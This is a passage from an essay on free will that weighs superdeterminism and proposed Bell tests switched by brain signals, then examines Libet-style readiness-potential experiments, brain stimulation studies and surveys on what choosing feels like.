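The experiments show nothing about whether the players chose freely. Some participants were computer programs, which the organisers tried to remove by blocking any account that sent more than ten digits in half a second. They did not try to identify a person's choices from the digits themselves, and as with Hadley's clockwork figure, a program could have produced the same ones. If every player had been a program with no access to the particles, the values of S would presumably have been the same.

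### Superdeterminism

Some physicists give up the independence condition to keep a local theory. Bell, who named such theories "superdeterministic", didn't expect to see a serious one.

*On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality* (Waegell, 2026) illustrates the idea with a goblin. Before each run, the goblin picks the particles' hidden variables and then makes the experimenters choose settings for which those variables give the results quantum mechanics predicts. Over many runs, each setting comes up about equally often and in no apparent pattern, so the experimenters notice nothing. Superdeterministic theories produce the same correlation between settings and hidden variables without a goblin. According to Waegell and McQueen, these theories rely on very special initial conditions, on a long run of flukes, or on laws that exclude certain combinations of settings and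 particles. The last two don't require determinism.

Every deterministic theory traces the settings to the distant past. Superdeterminism adds a link between Alice's setting and the particles she is about to measure. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) reports a common complaint that superdeterminism denies free will because hidden variables dating from the Big Bang determine the settings, but that reasoning would count against any deterministic theory.

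Waegell has a better version of the complaint. Alice might choose setting *a* on half of all runs, yet have zero probability of choosing it for some particles. On those runs she wrongly believes that she could have chosen *a*. Waegell and McQueen argue that superdeterminism conflicts with free will even on some prominent compatibilist accounts. I think a compatibilist can give the same answer as to van Inwagen. Alice would have chosen *a* if she had had a reason to, and the particles would then have been different. This is harder to accept about particles on their way to her instrument than about the state of the world in 1900, but the reasoning is the same. The two sides could agree on every probability and still disagree about what Alice could have done.

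Most physicists dislike superdeterminism for another reason. The physicist Anton Zeilinger has said that experiments would be pointless without free experimenters, because nature could determine which questions we ask and so lead us to false conclusions. The worry is reasonable, but science needs experimenters' choices to be independent of what they are measuring, which doesn't require free will. In a drug trial, doctors can toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and it doesn't matter that the coin has no will. The trial would be worthless if the coin somehow always gave the drug to the healthiest patients. Waegell and McQueen think superdeterminism doesn't necessarily undermine the scientific method, and call it "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific.

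### Switching the settings with brain signals

Abellán and colleagues write that nobody can test superdeterminism. *Proposal to use Humans to switch settings in a Bell experiment* (Hardy, 2017) describes a way to test it in combination with dualism. Suppose matter is local and superdeterministic, but minds act on brains from outside the physical world. Ordinary Bell experiments would then give S above 2, because information about the coming settings would already have reached the particles. But if minds switched the settings at both ends at the last moment, that information would not have reached the particles, and S should not exceed 2.

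Hardy proposes two stations about 100 kilometres apart, with about 100 people at each end wearing headsets that record electrical activity from the scalp and use it to switch the settings. He uses these signals rather than button presses because light covers the distance in a third of a millisecond. Hardy assumes that each person produces about ten suitable signals a second. Using figures from a 2010 experiment between La Palma and Tenerife, he estimates that only about one particle pair in a hundred would meet a fresh signal at both ends. Reaching a result of six standard deviations would take about two hours.

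If S fell, the experimenters would first have to rule out a fault in the equipment. Hardy suggests replaying recordings of the same brain signals, or delaying the live ones until light has had time to cross between the two sides. If minds were responsible, the effect should disappear either way. On his more optimistic days he puts the probability of a positive result at one or two per cent. In an earlier paper, *Bell inequalities with retarded settings* (2015), he more or less fully expected quantum mechanics to hold.

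Before any interpretation, a positive result would be an S of at most 2 for live signals and above 2 for recordings. This would be one of the most important discoveries in physics. It would show that quantum mechanics fails in these conditions and that brains supply something that random number generators don't.

But that result would not show that anyone had made a decision. Hardy doesn't require the participants to intend to switch anything, and suggests that they might do mathematics. He writes that the important point is whether the laws of physics can "anticipate" what minds do to matter, not whether people have free will. The signals might even follow a deterministic rule, as long as the particles' behaviour didn't already depend on it. So minds that obeyed strict laws of their own, as Stoica thinks any mind-stuff must, could produce the same result. To conclude that Alice chose, we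 would also need to know that a particular signal was her choosing, and the natural way to find out is to ask her.

Hardy thinks dualism would be the natural explanation of a positive result, and such a result would make dualism much more likely. The alternative he considers is that brains are a physical exception to superdeterminism, but then atoms inside a brain would have to obey different laws from atoms outside it. A negative result would prove much less, because the effect requires both dualism and superdeterminism, and a dualist could conclude that matter isn't superdeterministic.

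### Palmer's deterministic model

In *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, Palmer (2025) gives up the independence condition to keep both deterministic laws and free experimenters. He starts from the way tiny differences grow. An uncertainty of one Planck length, 10⁻³⁵ metres, in a billiard ball's position makes its direction completely uncertain after about 16 collisions. Physicists usually suppose that in a deterministic world even details this small were fixed at the Big Bang. Palmer proposes that nothing settles them until just before they are needed. This resembles Stoica's blanks in the initial state, except that Alice doesn't fill them in.

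Alice contributes a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the tiny details matter. Suppose those details supply two digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A brain that acts only if both digits are 1 will act a quarter of the time, and one that acts if at least one digit is 1 will act three quarters of the time. Both rules are deterministic, and past experience selects which one the brain uses. The writer Sam Harris asked how a chance release of chemicals in his brain could make his second cup of coffee a free choice. Palmer answers that this describes someone who doesn't care either way, whose number is 0.5. If Alice really wants the coffee, her number might be 0.9.

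This is a plausible sketch of how a noisy brain could make decisions, but it doesn't give Alice more control than other views do. Her past sets the number, and she has no influence over the digits. When the number is 0.5, the digits settle what happens, so Pereboom's objection that the agent settles nothing applies here too. Palmer defines free will as the capacity to make decisions that don't wholly depend on earlier events and that are consistent with the person's desires. The digits may satisfy the first condition, but his equations have no term for desires.

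Palmer's treatment of Bell experiments depends on a theory in which certain quantities must be rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers). He explains it with an apparatus that sends a particle along two paths. An experimenter can put a mirror where the paths meet to see interference, or remove it to see which path the particle took. An angle φ represents the difference between the paths. The theory requires the cosine of φ to be rational when the mirror is in, and φ itself to be rational when it is out. φ and its cosine are almost never both rational. For example, if the cosine is 0.75, φ is about 41.41 degrees, and its decimals never end or repeat.

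Palmer treats the exact value as the particle's hidden variable. It varies slightly from run to run, and no experimenter controls it. A particle measured with the mirror in therefore could not have been measured with the mirror out, and the independence condition fails. But he holds that the experimenter was free to remove the mirror, and would then have measured a particle with a different hidden variable. This is the compatibilist's answer, except that the particle would have been different instead of the past. Waegell and McQueen argue that Palmer's earlier theory, invariant set theory, need not violate the independence condition if the condition is about whether samples are representative.

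Palmer also needs the tiny details to be settled only when they matter, because otherwise the Big Bang would determine Alice's choice. His reasons are that nobody could observe such details, that time may not exist at that scale, and that it would be wasteful to fix them any earlier. But he also writes that everything larger than the Planck length would evolve the same way if they had all been fixed at the start. So no experiment could show that he is right, and his claim that Alice's choice is not predestined depends on what Stoica would call a metaphysical assumption.

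## What brain experiments record and what is read into them

Brain scientists can record a person's brain activity while that person makes a choice, which bears more directly on free will than a Bell experiment does. Several such experiments have convinced people that free will is an illusion. According to Stoica's second step, they can't show this, because an experiment that other people can repeat shows only how matter behaves. But much of the data in these experiments consists of people describing their own experience, so the experiments also test the second step.

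### The clock and the urge

When a person moves at a time of her own choosing, the voltage over the top of her head slowly becomes more negative beforehand, sometimes for a second or more. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered this "readiness potential" in 1965. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether the conscious wish to move begins as early as the readiness potential. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reported that the wish comes later.

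Suppose Alice had taken part. She sits in a reclining chair and looks at the centre of a round screen two metres away. A spot of light travels round the edge like the second hand of a clock, but completes each turn in 2.56 seconds. She waits for one full turn and then, whenever she feels like it, flicks her fingers or wrist. The experimenters have told her to let the urge appear on its own, without planning. Electrodes on her scalp record voltage, and electrodes on her forearm record when the muscle becomes active. A few seconds later, she says where the spot was when she first became aware of wanting to move.

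One build-up is too small to pick out from the rest of the brain's activity, so Libet and colleagues averaged recordings from 40 movements at a time. Five college students gave usable data, each in at least six sessions. When the students reported no planning, the build-up began on average 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and they reported feeling the urge on average 192 milliseconds before it. The build-up began about a third of a second before the reported urge, and the spot moved a little over an eighth of the way round the dial in that time. When the students recalled planning some of the movements, the build-up began about a second before the muscle became active.

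Libet and colleagues tested how accurately people can time events with such a clock. In some sessions the students reported when they felt a faint pulse on the hand, and on average they placed it 47 milliseconds too early. They unexpectedly placed their own movements 86 milliseconds before the muscle had started. The reported time of the urge shifted by about 50 milliseconds depending on whether a student had timed her movements earlier in the session. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness*, a later study, found that changing the clock's settings also shifts the reported time. These errors are too small to close the gap, and correcting for the early reports of the pulse widens it.

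Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a "freely voluntary" act before the person is aware of deciding to act, or at least before any awareness she can recall. They said this puts certain constraints on conscious control. Others went much further. In Science Focus' *How the experiment that nearly killed free will is still haunting neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Marcel Brass gives the usual interpretation as "unconscious processes precede and determine our intentional actions".

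Libet's recordings don't show that the build-up determines the movement. That would require evidence that the movement follows whenever the build-up occurs. The computer stored the voltage only when a muscle moved, so it never stored a build-up that wasn't followed by movement. The students sometimes felt an urge and didn't act on it, but the averages leave those occasions out. In a later experiment, Brass and his colleagues predicted, ten seconds before people decided, which button they would press, but the predictions were barely better than guessing. Libet's results therefore don't support Stoica's claim that neuroscience often shows we could not have done otherwise.

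The argument from timing also proves less than people think. As *Volition and the Brain* explains, it relies on the principle that causes come before their effects. An urge felt 200 milliseconds before a movement can't have caused a build-up of brain activity that started earlier. But it may still have helped to cause the movement, just as the fifth domino in a row helps to bring down the tenth even though it didn't knock over the first.

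The experiment's relevance to Alice's freedom also depends on when she decided. She had already agreed to come to the laboratory, sit in the chair and flick her wrist when she felt an urge. If she made a decision, she probably made it when she agreed. In the chair she was following an instruction to wait for something to happen to her, and three of the five students said that a movement occasionally surprised them, with no urge beforehand. *Beyond the “urge to move”* points out that a voluntary action involves deciding what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all, and that Libet's experiment dealt only with the "when".

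### Noise that reaches a threshold

For more than forty years, nearly everyone took the readiness potential as a sign that the brain was preparing a movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed instead that most of its build-up is noise.

In their model, a level of activity in the brain wanders up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. In each short time Δt, the level *x* changes by

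(*I* − *kx*)Δt + noise

Here *I* is a steady input that arises because the person has agreed to move fairly soon, and *k* is a leak that drains the activity away faster the higher it gets. Suppose *I* is 0.1 per second, *k* is 0.5 per second and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, the level would climb to 0.2, where the input and the leak balance, and stay there, so the person would never move. Noise makes the level fluctuate around 0.2, and eventually a run of upward fluctuations carries it over 0.3.

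The way the recordings were selected explains the smooth curve in the averages. Suppose a dog wanders round a field at random and sometimes touches the gate. Someone films it all day, keeps only the last minute before each touch, and averages the dog's distance from the gate. The average falls steadily to zero, as if the dog had spent each minute heading for the gate, because the edited film leaves out the minutes when it came close and wandered off again. Libet and colleagues likewise kept only the seconds before a movement, and brain noise, like the dog's position, changes gradually.

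Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's experiment with 16 people, who reported feeling the urge to press a button 152 milliseconds before they pressed it. The researchers set the three numbers in the model to best match how long people waited before pressing. With those same numbers, the model reproduced the readiness potential until 150 milliseconds before the press, accounting for 96 per cent of its variation.

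The researchers also tested a new prediction. While people were waiting for an urge, a click sometimes told them to press the button at once. If the fluctuations go on all the time, some clicks will come when the level is near the threshold, and people should respond to those clicks faster. The researchers compared the fastest third of responses with the slowest third. As predicted, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative for the fast responses. People could not have been preparing to respond to the click, because they didn't know it was coming. A few might have been about to press anyway, so the researchers asked them to say "coincidence" when this happened and left those trials out.

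Libet's team and Schurger's team found much the same curve but placed the decision at different times. Libet's team took the start of the curve as the start of the brain's decision. Schurger's team suggests keeping the word "decision" for the crossing of the threshold, which they put about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they felt the urge. On this reading, the long delay between the brain's decision and the person's awareness of it disappears. In both cases the researchers supply the label "decision", as Stoica says in his third step. But the experiments still give us a reason to prefer the second reading, because only that one predicted what would happen before the clicks.

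Schurger and colleagues say they have shown only that the readiness potential *could* be noise. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, a later paper by Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), gives a reason to think it isn't only noise. People waiting for something to appear on a screen could choose to skip ahead or, in other sessions, had to skip when told. Brain activity became more alike across trials before both kinds of skip, but more so when people chose the moment. That suggests some consistent preparation as well as fluctuation.

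In an example from Schurger and colleagues, applied here to Alice, she puts a cup of coffee within reach, reads the newspaper, and sooner or later takes a sip. Noise may explain why she reached for the cup at that moment and not half a second earlier. A compatibilist can accept this, since Alice drinks the coffee because she wants it and the noise affects only the timing. The noise doesn't help a libertarian, because in the model it is activity that the researchers can't predict in detail, which could be entirely deterministic. If it isn't, the moment of the sip is a matter of luck, and Pereboom's objection that the agent settles nothing applies again.

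Some people count such noise as freedom. Science Focus reports that the biochemist Danko Georgiev has calculated that quantum fluctuations give the brain 0.934 bits of free will per synapse each time a nerve cell fires. A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin, so by this measure a coin would seem to have slightly more free will than a synapse. Georgiev's figure may be a good measure of how unpredictable synapses are, but physics doesn't establish that this unpredictability is free will.

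### Choices that matter and choices that don't

Researchers have no agreed definition of a voluntary action. *Action fluency and conscious intention* describes a proposal with four features. The person is conscious of the action, it is spontaneous or new, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Most experiments deal with only one of these. Flicking a wrist when the urge arrives is largely spontaneous, but it serves no goal, and the participant has no reason to do it now rather than two seconds later.

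Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared pointless choices with choices that had consequences. Their 18 participants first rated a list of non-profit organisations. They then saw the organisations in pairs and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks of trials, they chose which organisation should get $1,000. In others, each organisation would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

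People took 2.33 seconds on average to decide on donations and 0.99 seconds to make pointless choices. Their donations agreed with their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time, and their pointless choices 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The readiness potential appeared before the pointless choices and was missing, or at least much weaker, before the donations. In the last second before a choice, the voltage fell nearly seven times as steeply for pointless choices as for donations. Maoz and colleagues checked that the difference in speed didn't explain this, for example by comparing each person's slower pointless choices with the same person's faster donations.

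It is safer to say that the readiness potential was much weaker before donations than to say it was missing. Five of the 18 people still showed a significant downward slope before donations, compared with 14 before pointless choices. The first statistical test for the absence of a readiness potential was inconclusive, and the evidence for its absence became moderate only when the researchers measured the voltage from a different starting point.

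Even so, the missing readiness potential is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extend Libet's result to choosing a job or a husband. If the readiness potential were the brain's general way of deciding things, it should have appeared before the donations too. Maoz and colleagues explain its absence with a two-part version of the noise model. One part, under the electrode at the top of the head, produces pointless choices from noise. The other, which they place in an area they call "Region X", compares how much the person values the options.

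Nobody recorded Region X. If Region X had settled every donation unconsciously, a second before the person knew, the electrode at the top of her head would have recorded the same signal. The experiment also had no clock, so it didn't measure when anyone became aware of choosing. It removes a reason for thinking that important decisions begin unconsciously, but it isn't evidence that they begin consciously. Maoz and colleagues add that people can be morally responsible only for deliberate decisions. That view is reasonable but philosophical, and a hard incompatibilist would deny that raising the stakes to $1,000 makes anyone more responsible.

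*Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) got attention for finding that the brain treats free and forced choices alike. Members of the team wrote in Scientific American that our brains make the two "in surprisingly similar ways". The researchers asked 49 adults to collect colourful balloons. On "voluntary" trials the balloon had two colours and participants chose one, while on "forced" trials it had only one colour, which they had to choose. As soon as they had decided, they pressed a key with their right middle finger, and only afterwards did they indicate which colour they had picked. Because they pressed the same key whatever they chose, the signals before the press couldn't come from choosing between hands.

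Fong and colleagues measured three brain signals. The first is a positive voltage towards the back of the head, which rises while people decide what they are seeing. The second is a rhythm over the part of the brain that controls the hand, which weakens as a movement approaches. The third is a form of the readiness potential over the same area. The first two behaved as a threshold model predicts, changing faster when people decided faster and reaching about the same level just before the key press however long the decision took. The third showed little sign of this, and Fong and colleagues think it may reflect only the last stage of preparing the finger to move. Just before the press, none of the three differed reliably between voluntary and forced trials.

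A free choice may still differ from recognising a colour. Someone who composes a letter and someone who copies one may use the same printer, and studying the printer would teach us little about composing. Fong and colleagues suggest that preferences and goals feed into the process when people choose freely, and the colour on the screen does when they respond to a colour. Their averages might also have missed small differences. People took about a quarter of a second longer over the voluntary choices, and the rhythm over the hand area differed between the two conditions more than 400 milliseconds before the press. *The neurophysiology underlying Hick’s law* (2026) reports that self-determined choices rely more on frontal brain regions that evaluate options, and warns that experiments on forced choices may miss how people decide in ordinary life.

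This experiment counted a choice as "voluntary" when the balloon had two colours and there was no correct answer. That is a sensible definition for an experiment, but philosophers who disagree about free will could all adopt it and go on disagreeing, since even a hard incompatibilist accepts that some choices meet it.

### Whether the brain has a stage called deciding

Fong and colleagues treat the key press as the moment the participant commits to a choice. Tom James, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, thinks researchers shouldn't assume that a button press has a separate decision behind it. Nield (2026) reports his argument in *A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions*. The argument rests on reasoning and includes no new experiment.

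James argues against what he calls the sandwich model, in which the brain senses something, thinks about it, and then acts. He thinks there is no middle stage, and that the feeling of deliberating about pizza toppings and the act of ordering one come from the same brain activity. Explaining behaviour by a controller in the brain, he argues, puts a person inside your brain, who would need another person inside hers, and so on. He grants that the brain "produces behavior that is well described" as decision-making, but thinks it doesn't need a decision-making process to do so.

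James compares this to saying that a university decided to close early, which is useful shorthand for a lot of meetings and phone calls but doesn't identify who did what. He also describes a robot with two rules, to turn towards its target and to avoid collisions. It may end up following the walls of a room, which looks like a strategy, but he says we know it isn't one because nobody built a strategy-making system into the robot.

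The argument against a little person in the head is sound, but few scientists believe in one. In the noise model, a level crosses a threshold, and nothing has to monitor or interpret the level. James also needs a reason to reject simple stages like this. According to Nield, James points out that seeing has eyes and acting has hands, but deciding has no organ of its own. Remembering has none either, and we don't conclude that the brain has no process for it.

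The robot doesn't help much, because we know what is inside it. We don't have the blueprint of the brain, and the dispute is about whether the brain contains anything like a decision stage. The first signal that Fong and colleagues measured is some evidence that it does, because the signal appears over a different part of the head from the activity that prepares the hand. James could answer that the experiment's design separated deciding from acting, since people had to press a key to announce that they had decided. He would like researchers to study choices in more natural settings, where the two may not be so clearly separate.

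The university example is the best of his comparisons, but it supports a milder conclusion. The university did decide to close early, and the students went home because of it, even though nobody can point to the moment it decided because many people contributed in several meetings. If Alice's deciding is spread through her brain in the same way, then she did decide, but it is a mistake to identify one signal as her decision, and a compatibilist should be content with that.

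James and Stoica agree that nobody finds a "decision" by examining matter. James treats the word as a convenient description of behaviour, which an observer could apply to a person, a university or a robot, while Stoica thinks we get it from our own experience of choosing. If James is right, Stoica's fourth step is wrong, or at least incomplete. But James also says that our actions *feel* as if decisions cause them, and he needs that feeling to explain why the sandwich model is so tempting.

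### Urges from an electrode

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain of a conscious patient with a small electric current to find out which parts they must avoid damaging. In 1991, Itzhak Fried and colleagues described 13 patients with epilepsy who had grids of electrodes on the surface of their brains. When the team stimulated the supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps to organise movement, some patients reported an "urge" to move a part of the body, or a feeling that it was about to move. In some places, a stronger current made the same part move.

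Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported in 2009 on seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients said they wanted to move a hand, an arm or a foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved or spoken, though recordings from their muscles showed no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients' limbs and mouths moved, but they firmly denied having moved.

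These results show that an electrode can produce the feeling of being about to act. This is a problem for a libertarian who offers that feeling as proof that she is the source of her actions. The results don't show that the will is an illusion, though people sometimes argue that they do because a surgeon can switch it on. A current applied to the back of the brain can make people see flashes of light, and we don't conclude that sight is an illusion. The patients also reported wanting to move, and a person can want to move without deciding to.

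These are the hardest cases for someone who doubts that inner experience belongs in the data. When Fried used a weak current, the patients' limbs didn't move, and the whole finding was what the patients said. If he had recorded only their limb movements, he would have had to report that the current had no effect.

### The participants' reports

The experiments differ in how much they depend on what people say.

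| Experiment | Recorded from outside | Supplied by the participant | Read into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libet and colleagues | Scalp voltage, start of muscle activity | Position of the spot at the first urge; whether she had planned to move | The brain initiates a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to |
| Schurger and colleagues | Scalp voltage, times of clicks and button presses | Position of the spot at the urge; the word "coincidence" | The brain decides when noise crosses a threshold |
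| Maoz and colleagues | Scalp voltage, choice of key, time taken | Earlier ratings of the organisations; a key press to show she had decided | Pointless and deliberate choices have different mechanisms |
| Fong and colleagues | Scalp voltage, time of key press | A key press to show she had decided; the colour chosen | Free and forced choices form in the same way |
| Fried 1991, Desmurget 2009 | Place and strength of the current, movement | An urge, or a belief that she had moved | The stimulated area helps to produce the intention to move |

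Libet and colleagues sorted the voltage curves in their experiment into types partly by whether students recalled planning, so even the figure of 535 milliseconds depends on what the students remembered about their own minds.

Someone who wants to defend Stoica's second step can say that a report is also a piece of matter's behaviour. A student's mouth moves and sound comes out. Described in this way, Libet's finding is that a voltage starts to change about a third of a second before the moment that matches a number the student later says aloud. Anyone can repeat this, and it mentions nobody's experience. But it doesn't mention awareness either, so it could hardly have upset anyone about free will. To get the finding that made Libet famous, we have to believe that the student really felt an urge, and felt it at roughly the time she said. (Some philosophers would take her words as evidence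 only of what she *believes* she felt.)

The second step, that a repeatable experiment records only how matter behaves, is therefore true only if we leave out part of what the scientists do. They take people's word about their experience, and others can still repeat the work. Libet's students put the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, and people in France nearly thirty years later put it at about 150. Nobody else can feel a student's urge, but other researchers can ask other people and see whether the answers agree. A more accurate version of the step would add "unless the researchers trust what people say about themselves."

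This correction helps Stoica's fourth step, which needed more support than a claim about where the idea of free will came from. Libet's experiment provides some of that support. The researchers had no instrument to measure when a student became aware of wanting to move, so they asked her. They could do this because they knew from their own experience what wanting to move is like, and assumed that she did too. The experiment therefore used inner experience as evidence and relied on Stoica's fifth step, in which we take other people to be like us.

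Brain experiments support bringing in inner experience only for claims about what people are aware of. Maoz and colleagues could tell deliberate choices from pointless ones by checking whether people gave money to the organisations they had rated highly. A psychologist could do something similar with a parrot and two kinds of nut, without supposing that the parrot feels anything. If such a test is enough to identify a choice, then some of what scientists learn about choices doesn't depend on inner experience, though the meaning of the word "choice" may.

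The neuroscientist and philosopher Adina Roskies has a different explanation for why these experiments leave the question open. She told Science Focus that researchers have studied intentions, decisions and the start of movements, but that none of this is "directly investigating the question of freedom itself". In her view, philosophers must first work out what would count as freedom. Stoica would agree that something is missing from the recordings, but he thinks it comes from experience, while Roskies thinks it is a definition. If she is right, a good enough definition might let scientists look for freedom in the brain without asking anyone how it feels.

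Schurger and colleagues mention that crayfish show a build-up of nerve activity one or two seconds before they start to move, much like ours. Scientists can record this build-up and time the movement exactly, but they can't do Libet's experiment on a crayfish. Libet's subjects had to report where a moving spot was when they first felt the urge to move, which a crayfish can't do.

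## What inner experience supplies, and how far it can be trusted

Libet's experiment depended on inner experience, and according to Stoica, so does our idea of free will. The fourth step of Stoica's argument is that this idea comes from our own experience of choosing, and the fifth and last is that we extend it to other people because we take them to be like us. Philosophers argued about both steps long before anyone recorded brain activity, and psychologists have since tested some of the philosophers' assumptions.

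### Where the idea of choosing comes from

In 1690, the English philosopher John Locke asked how we get the idea of active power, the power to start a change rather than pass one on. He thought we learn little about it from watching objects, since a billiard ball that knocks another only passes on motion it received from the cue. He thought our clearest idea of active power comes from looking inward and noticing that we can begin or stop a thought, or a movement of the hand, simply by preferring to.

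Thomas Reid, writing in 1788, thought it very probable that without awareness of our own efforts we would have no idea of a cause at all. But he held that we are conscious only of making an effort, and that we infer we have a power because nobody can exert a power she lacks.

David Hume had rejected this kind of account forty years earlier. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, quote his claim that we don't get the idea of power from any "consciousness of power within ourselves". He argued that when a man who has just lost the use of his arm first tries to move it, the effort feels as it always did. Since the feeling is the same with or without the power, it can't be an awareness of the power. Hume also pointed out that when Alice wills her hand to close, the first things to change are nerves and muscles she may never have heard of. If she could feel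 her will producing the movement, she should also feel how it does so. Hume thought we learn what our wills can do the way we learn what fire can do, by finding that one thing regularly follows another.

Hume's paralysed man shows that feeling yourself try to move doesn't prove that you can. But he can still decide to lift his arm, and he knows he has decided even though the arm doesn't move. So the example doesn't undermine Alice's awareness of choosing, which is all Stoica needs for a claim about where the idea came from. That awareness isn't enough to establish libertarian free will. Locke and Reid started from much the same awareness, but Reid concluded that people cause their own acts of will, while Locke thought that asking whether the will is free made as little sense as asking whether someone's sleep is swift.

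### A scientist who has never chosen anything

Stoica thinks we would probably never have come up with the idea of free will just by examining matter. We can test this by imagining a scientist, Vera, who maps brains in complete detail but has never chosen anything. She is hard to imagine, since ordinary scientists choose what to measure next. Vera would have to receive one record after another and see the patterns in them without choosing to.

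If Vera read the records of Alice's mornings, she would find that reaching for a cup differs from the jerk of a knee under a doctor's hammer. Before the reach, she might find groups of nerve cells linked to coffee and to tea competing for a while, with the outcome depending on traces of earlier mornings and the smell from the jar. She might invent a word for this, say "settling". She could form this idea without ever having settled anything herself, since scientists have often formed ideas of things that nobody experiences, such as genes. A compatibilist could say that she had discovered choosing under another name.

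Vera would have much less reason to think that Alice could have chosen tea with everything else exactly the same, or that Alice was the uncaused source of what happened. If the records were deterministic, nothing in them would suggest either idea. If they weren't, Vera would only write down a probability. Stoica's claim is therefore convincing about libertarian free will but doubtful about compatibilist free will.

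Even the libertarian idea could have come from a source other than the experience of choosing. Chisholm noted that he was treating people as unmoved movers, a privilege some would reserve for God. People may first have thought of an unmoved mover when they wondered how the world began, and only later applied the idea to themselves. To rule this out, Stoica would need to show that the experience of choosing contains something like an unmoved mover, or at least an open future.

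### From one case to everyone else

John Stuart Mill gave a classic defence of the inference that other people have minds in 1865. In his own case, he could observe something affecting his body, then a feeling, then his own action. In other people he could observe only the first and last of these. Since their bodies and behaviour resembled his, he inferred that they had feelings in between too.

This inference has a well-known weakness, which is that it generalises from one person. Suppose Alice starts out thinking that the proportion of people who experience choosing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. She then finds that she has the experience herself. By a rule that goes back to Laplace, she should now give the next person a two-thirds probability of having it too, but the probability that the next 98 people all have it is only 2%. Even these figures are too high, since Alice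 could not have looked and found that she had no experiences.

We can generalize from one case if we already know that cases of its kind are alike. A chemist who melts a single pure sample of a new compound expects other pure samples to melt at the same temperature. People have a common ancestry and their brains develop in much the same way, so it would be very strange if one brain came with the experience of hesitating between two cups and the next one didn't. Alice also knows how her own experience changes when she is tired, drunk or coming round from an anaesthetic, so she has more than one observation to go on. This argument is a good answer to someone who doubts that other people have any experience of choosing. But it assumes that experience depends on the brain in the same way in everyone, and Alice can check that dependence only in herself.

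It is much less safe to assume that other people's experience of choosing matches one's own in detail. The philosopher Keith Lehrer wrote in 1960 that a certain description of choosing matched what he found by introspection, and added, "I cannot believe that others do not find the same". Nahmias and colleagues call this the "universality assumption" and set out to test it.

### What choosing feels like

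Some philosophers say that choosing feels undetermined. John Searle, describing his own experience, says we sense that we could be doing something else right now with all other conditions the same. Mill, also describing his own experience, said that whenever he imagined having acted differently, he also imagined some difference beforehand, such as knowing something he hadn't known or wanting something more strongly.

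Nahmias and colleagues presented the two descriptions to 96 undergraduates who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined or remembered a difficult decision, imagined thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", and picked the statement that best described what they meant. About 62 per cent said they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. Another 35 per cent said they could have even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same, and 3 per cent accepted neither statement.

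The students favored the compatibilist description overall, but their disagreement matters more for Stoica's fifth step. Either people's experiences of choosing differ, or many people can't describe them accurately. In both cases, Alice can't learn the details of Bob's experience by examining her own.

Nahmias and colleagues also describe a forgotten experiment that closely resembles Alice's mornings. In 1927, the psychologist Honoria Wells published a study in which six people, including herself, learned the tastes of eight liquids with nonsense names. Over hundreds of trials they chose one of two liquids to drink and immediately described everything that had gone through their minds. Many of the descriptions are passive. In one, a liquid called Ziv "seemed to draw me", and in another the drinker "accepted rather than chose".

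Phrases such as "consciousness of action" appeared only in later trials, after subjects had said they were missing something in the choice and Wells had told them to watch for it. She compared this to training a beginner to use a microscope. But a cell is on the slide whether or not the beginner notices it, and nobody knows whether an active self is also there when unnoticed. Wells's subjects already knew the theories of the day, which may have taught them what to report. If so, the idea of a self that causes its choices helped shape the experience that Stoica thinks the idea came from.

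Malcolm Westcott's surveys, published in 1988, are awkward for libertarians such as Kane, who look for free will in evenly balanced choices. Westcott described seven kinds of situation and asked people how free they felt in each. Deciding between two important and apparently equal options got the lowest rating, while working towards a long-term goal got one of the highest.

Other evidence favours the libertarian description. Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, thought that the survey of students was flawed because, among other faults, it asked about past decisions, for which the feeling of choosing may have faded, and didn't check that students understood the phrase "exactly the same". So the researchers recruited people online and first asked whether it felt as though they could take either of two options. Those who agreed then had a lesson on determinism, which the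 researchers called "causal completeness". In one example, if we could replay the whole past up to the moment when Barack Obama picked Joe Biden as his running mate, including everything in Obama's mind, he would pick Biden again. Participants had to answer two questions about the lesson correctly, with a second chance at each, before continuing. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that determinism would conflict with what they had reported.

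| What people considered | Number of people | Average agreement that determinism conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a sled left or right, imagined as about to happen | 27 | 4.93 |
| Steering a sled left or right, imagined as long past | 45 | 5.24 |
| An imagined gift to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| A real gift to one of two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| A real gift to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
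| Pressing one of two buttons, one of which paid a bonus | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which button paid the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

An average above 4 means that people tended to see a conflict, and they did so for every kind of choice, real or imagined. They saw none between determinism and not knowing where the bonus was, so they weren't simply agreeing that determinism conflicts with everything.

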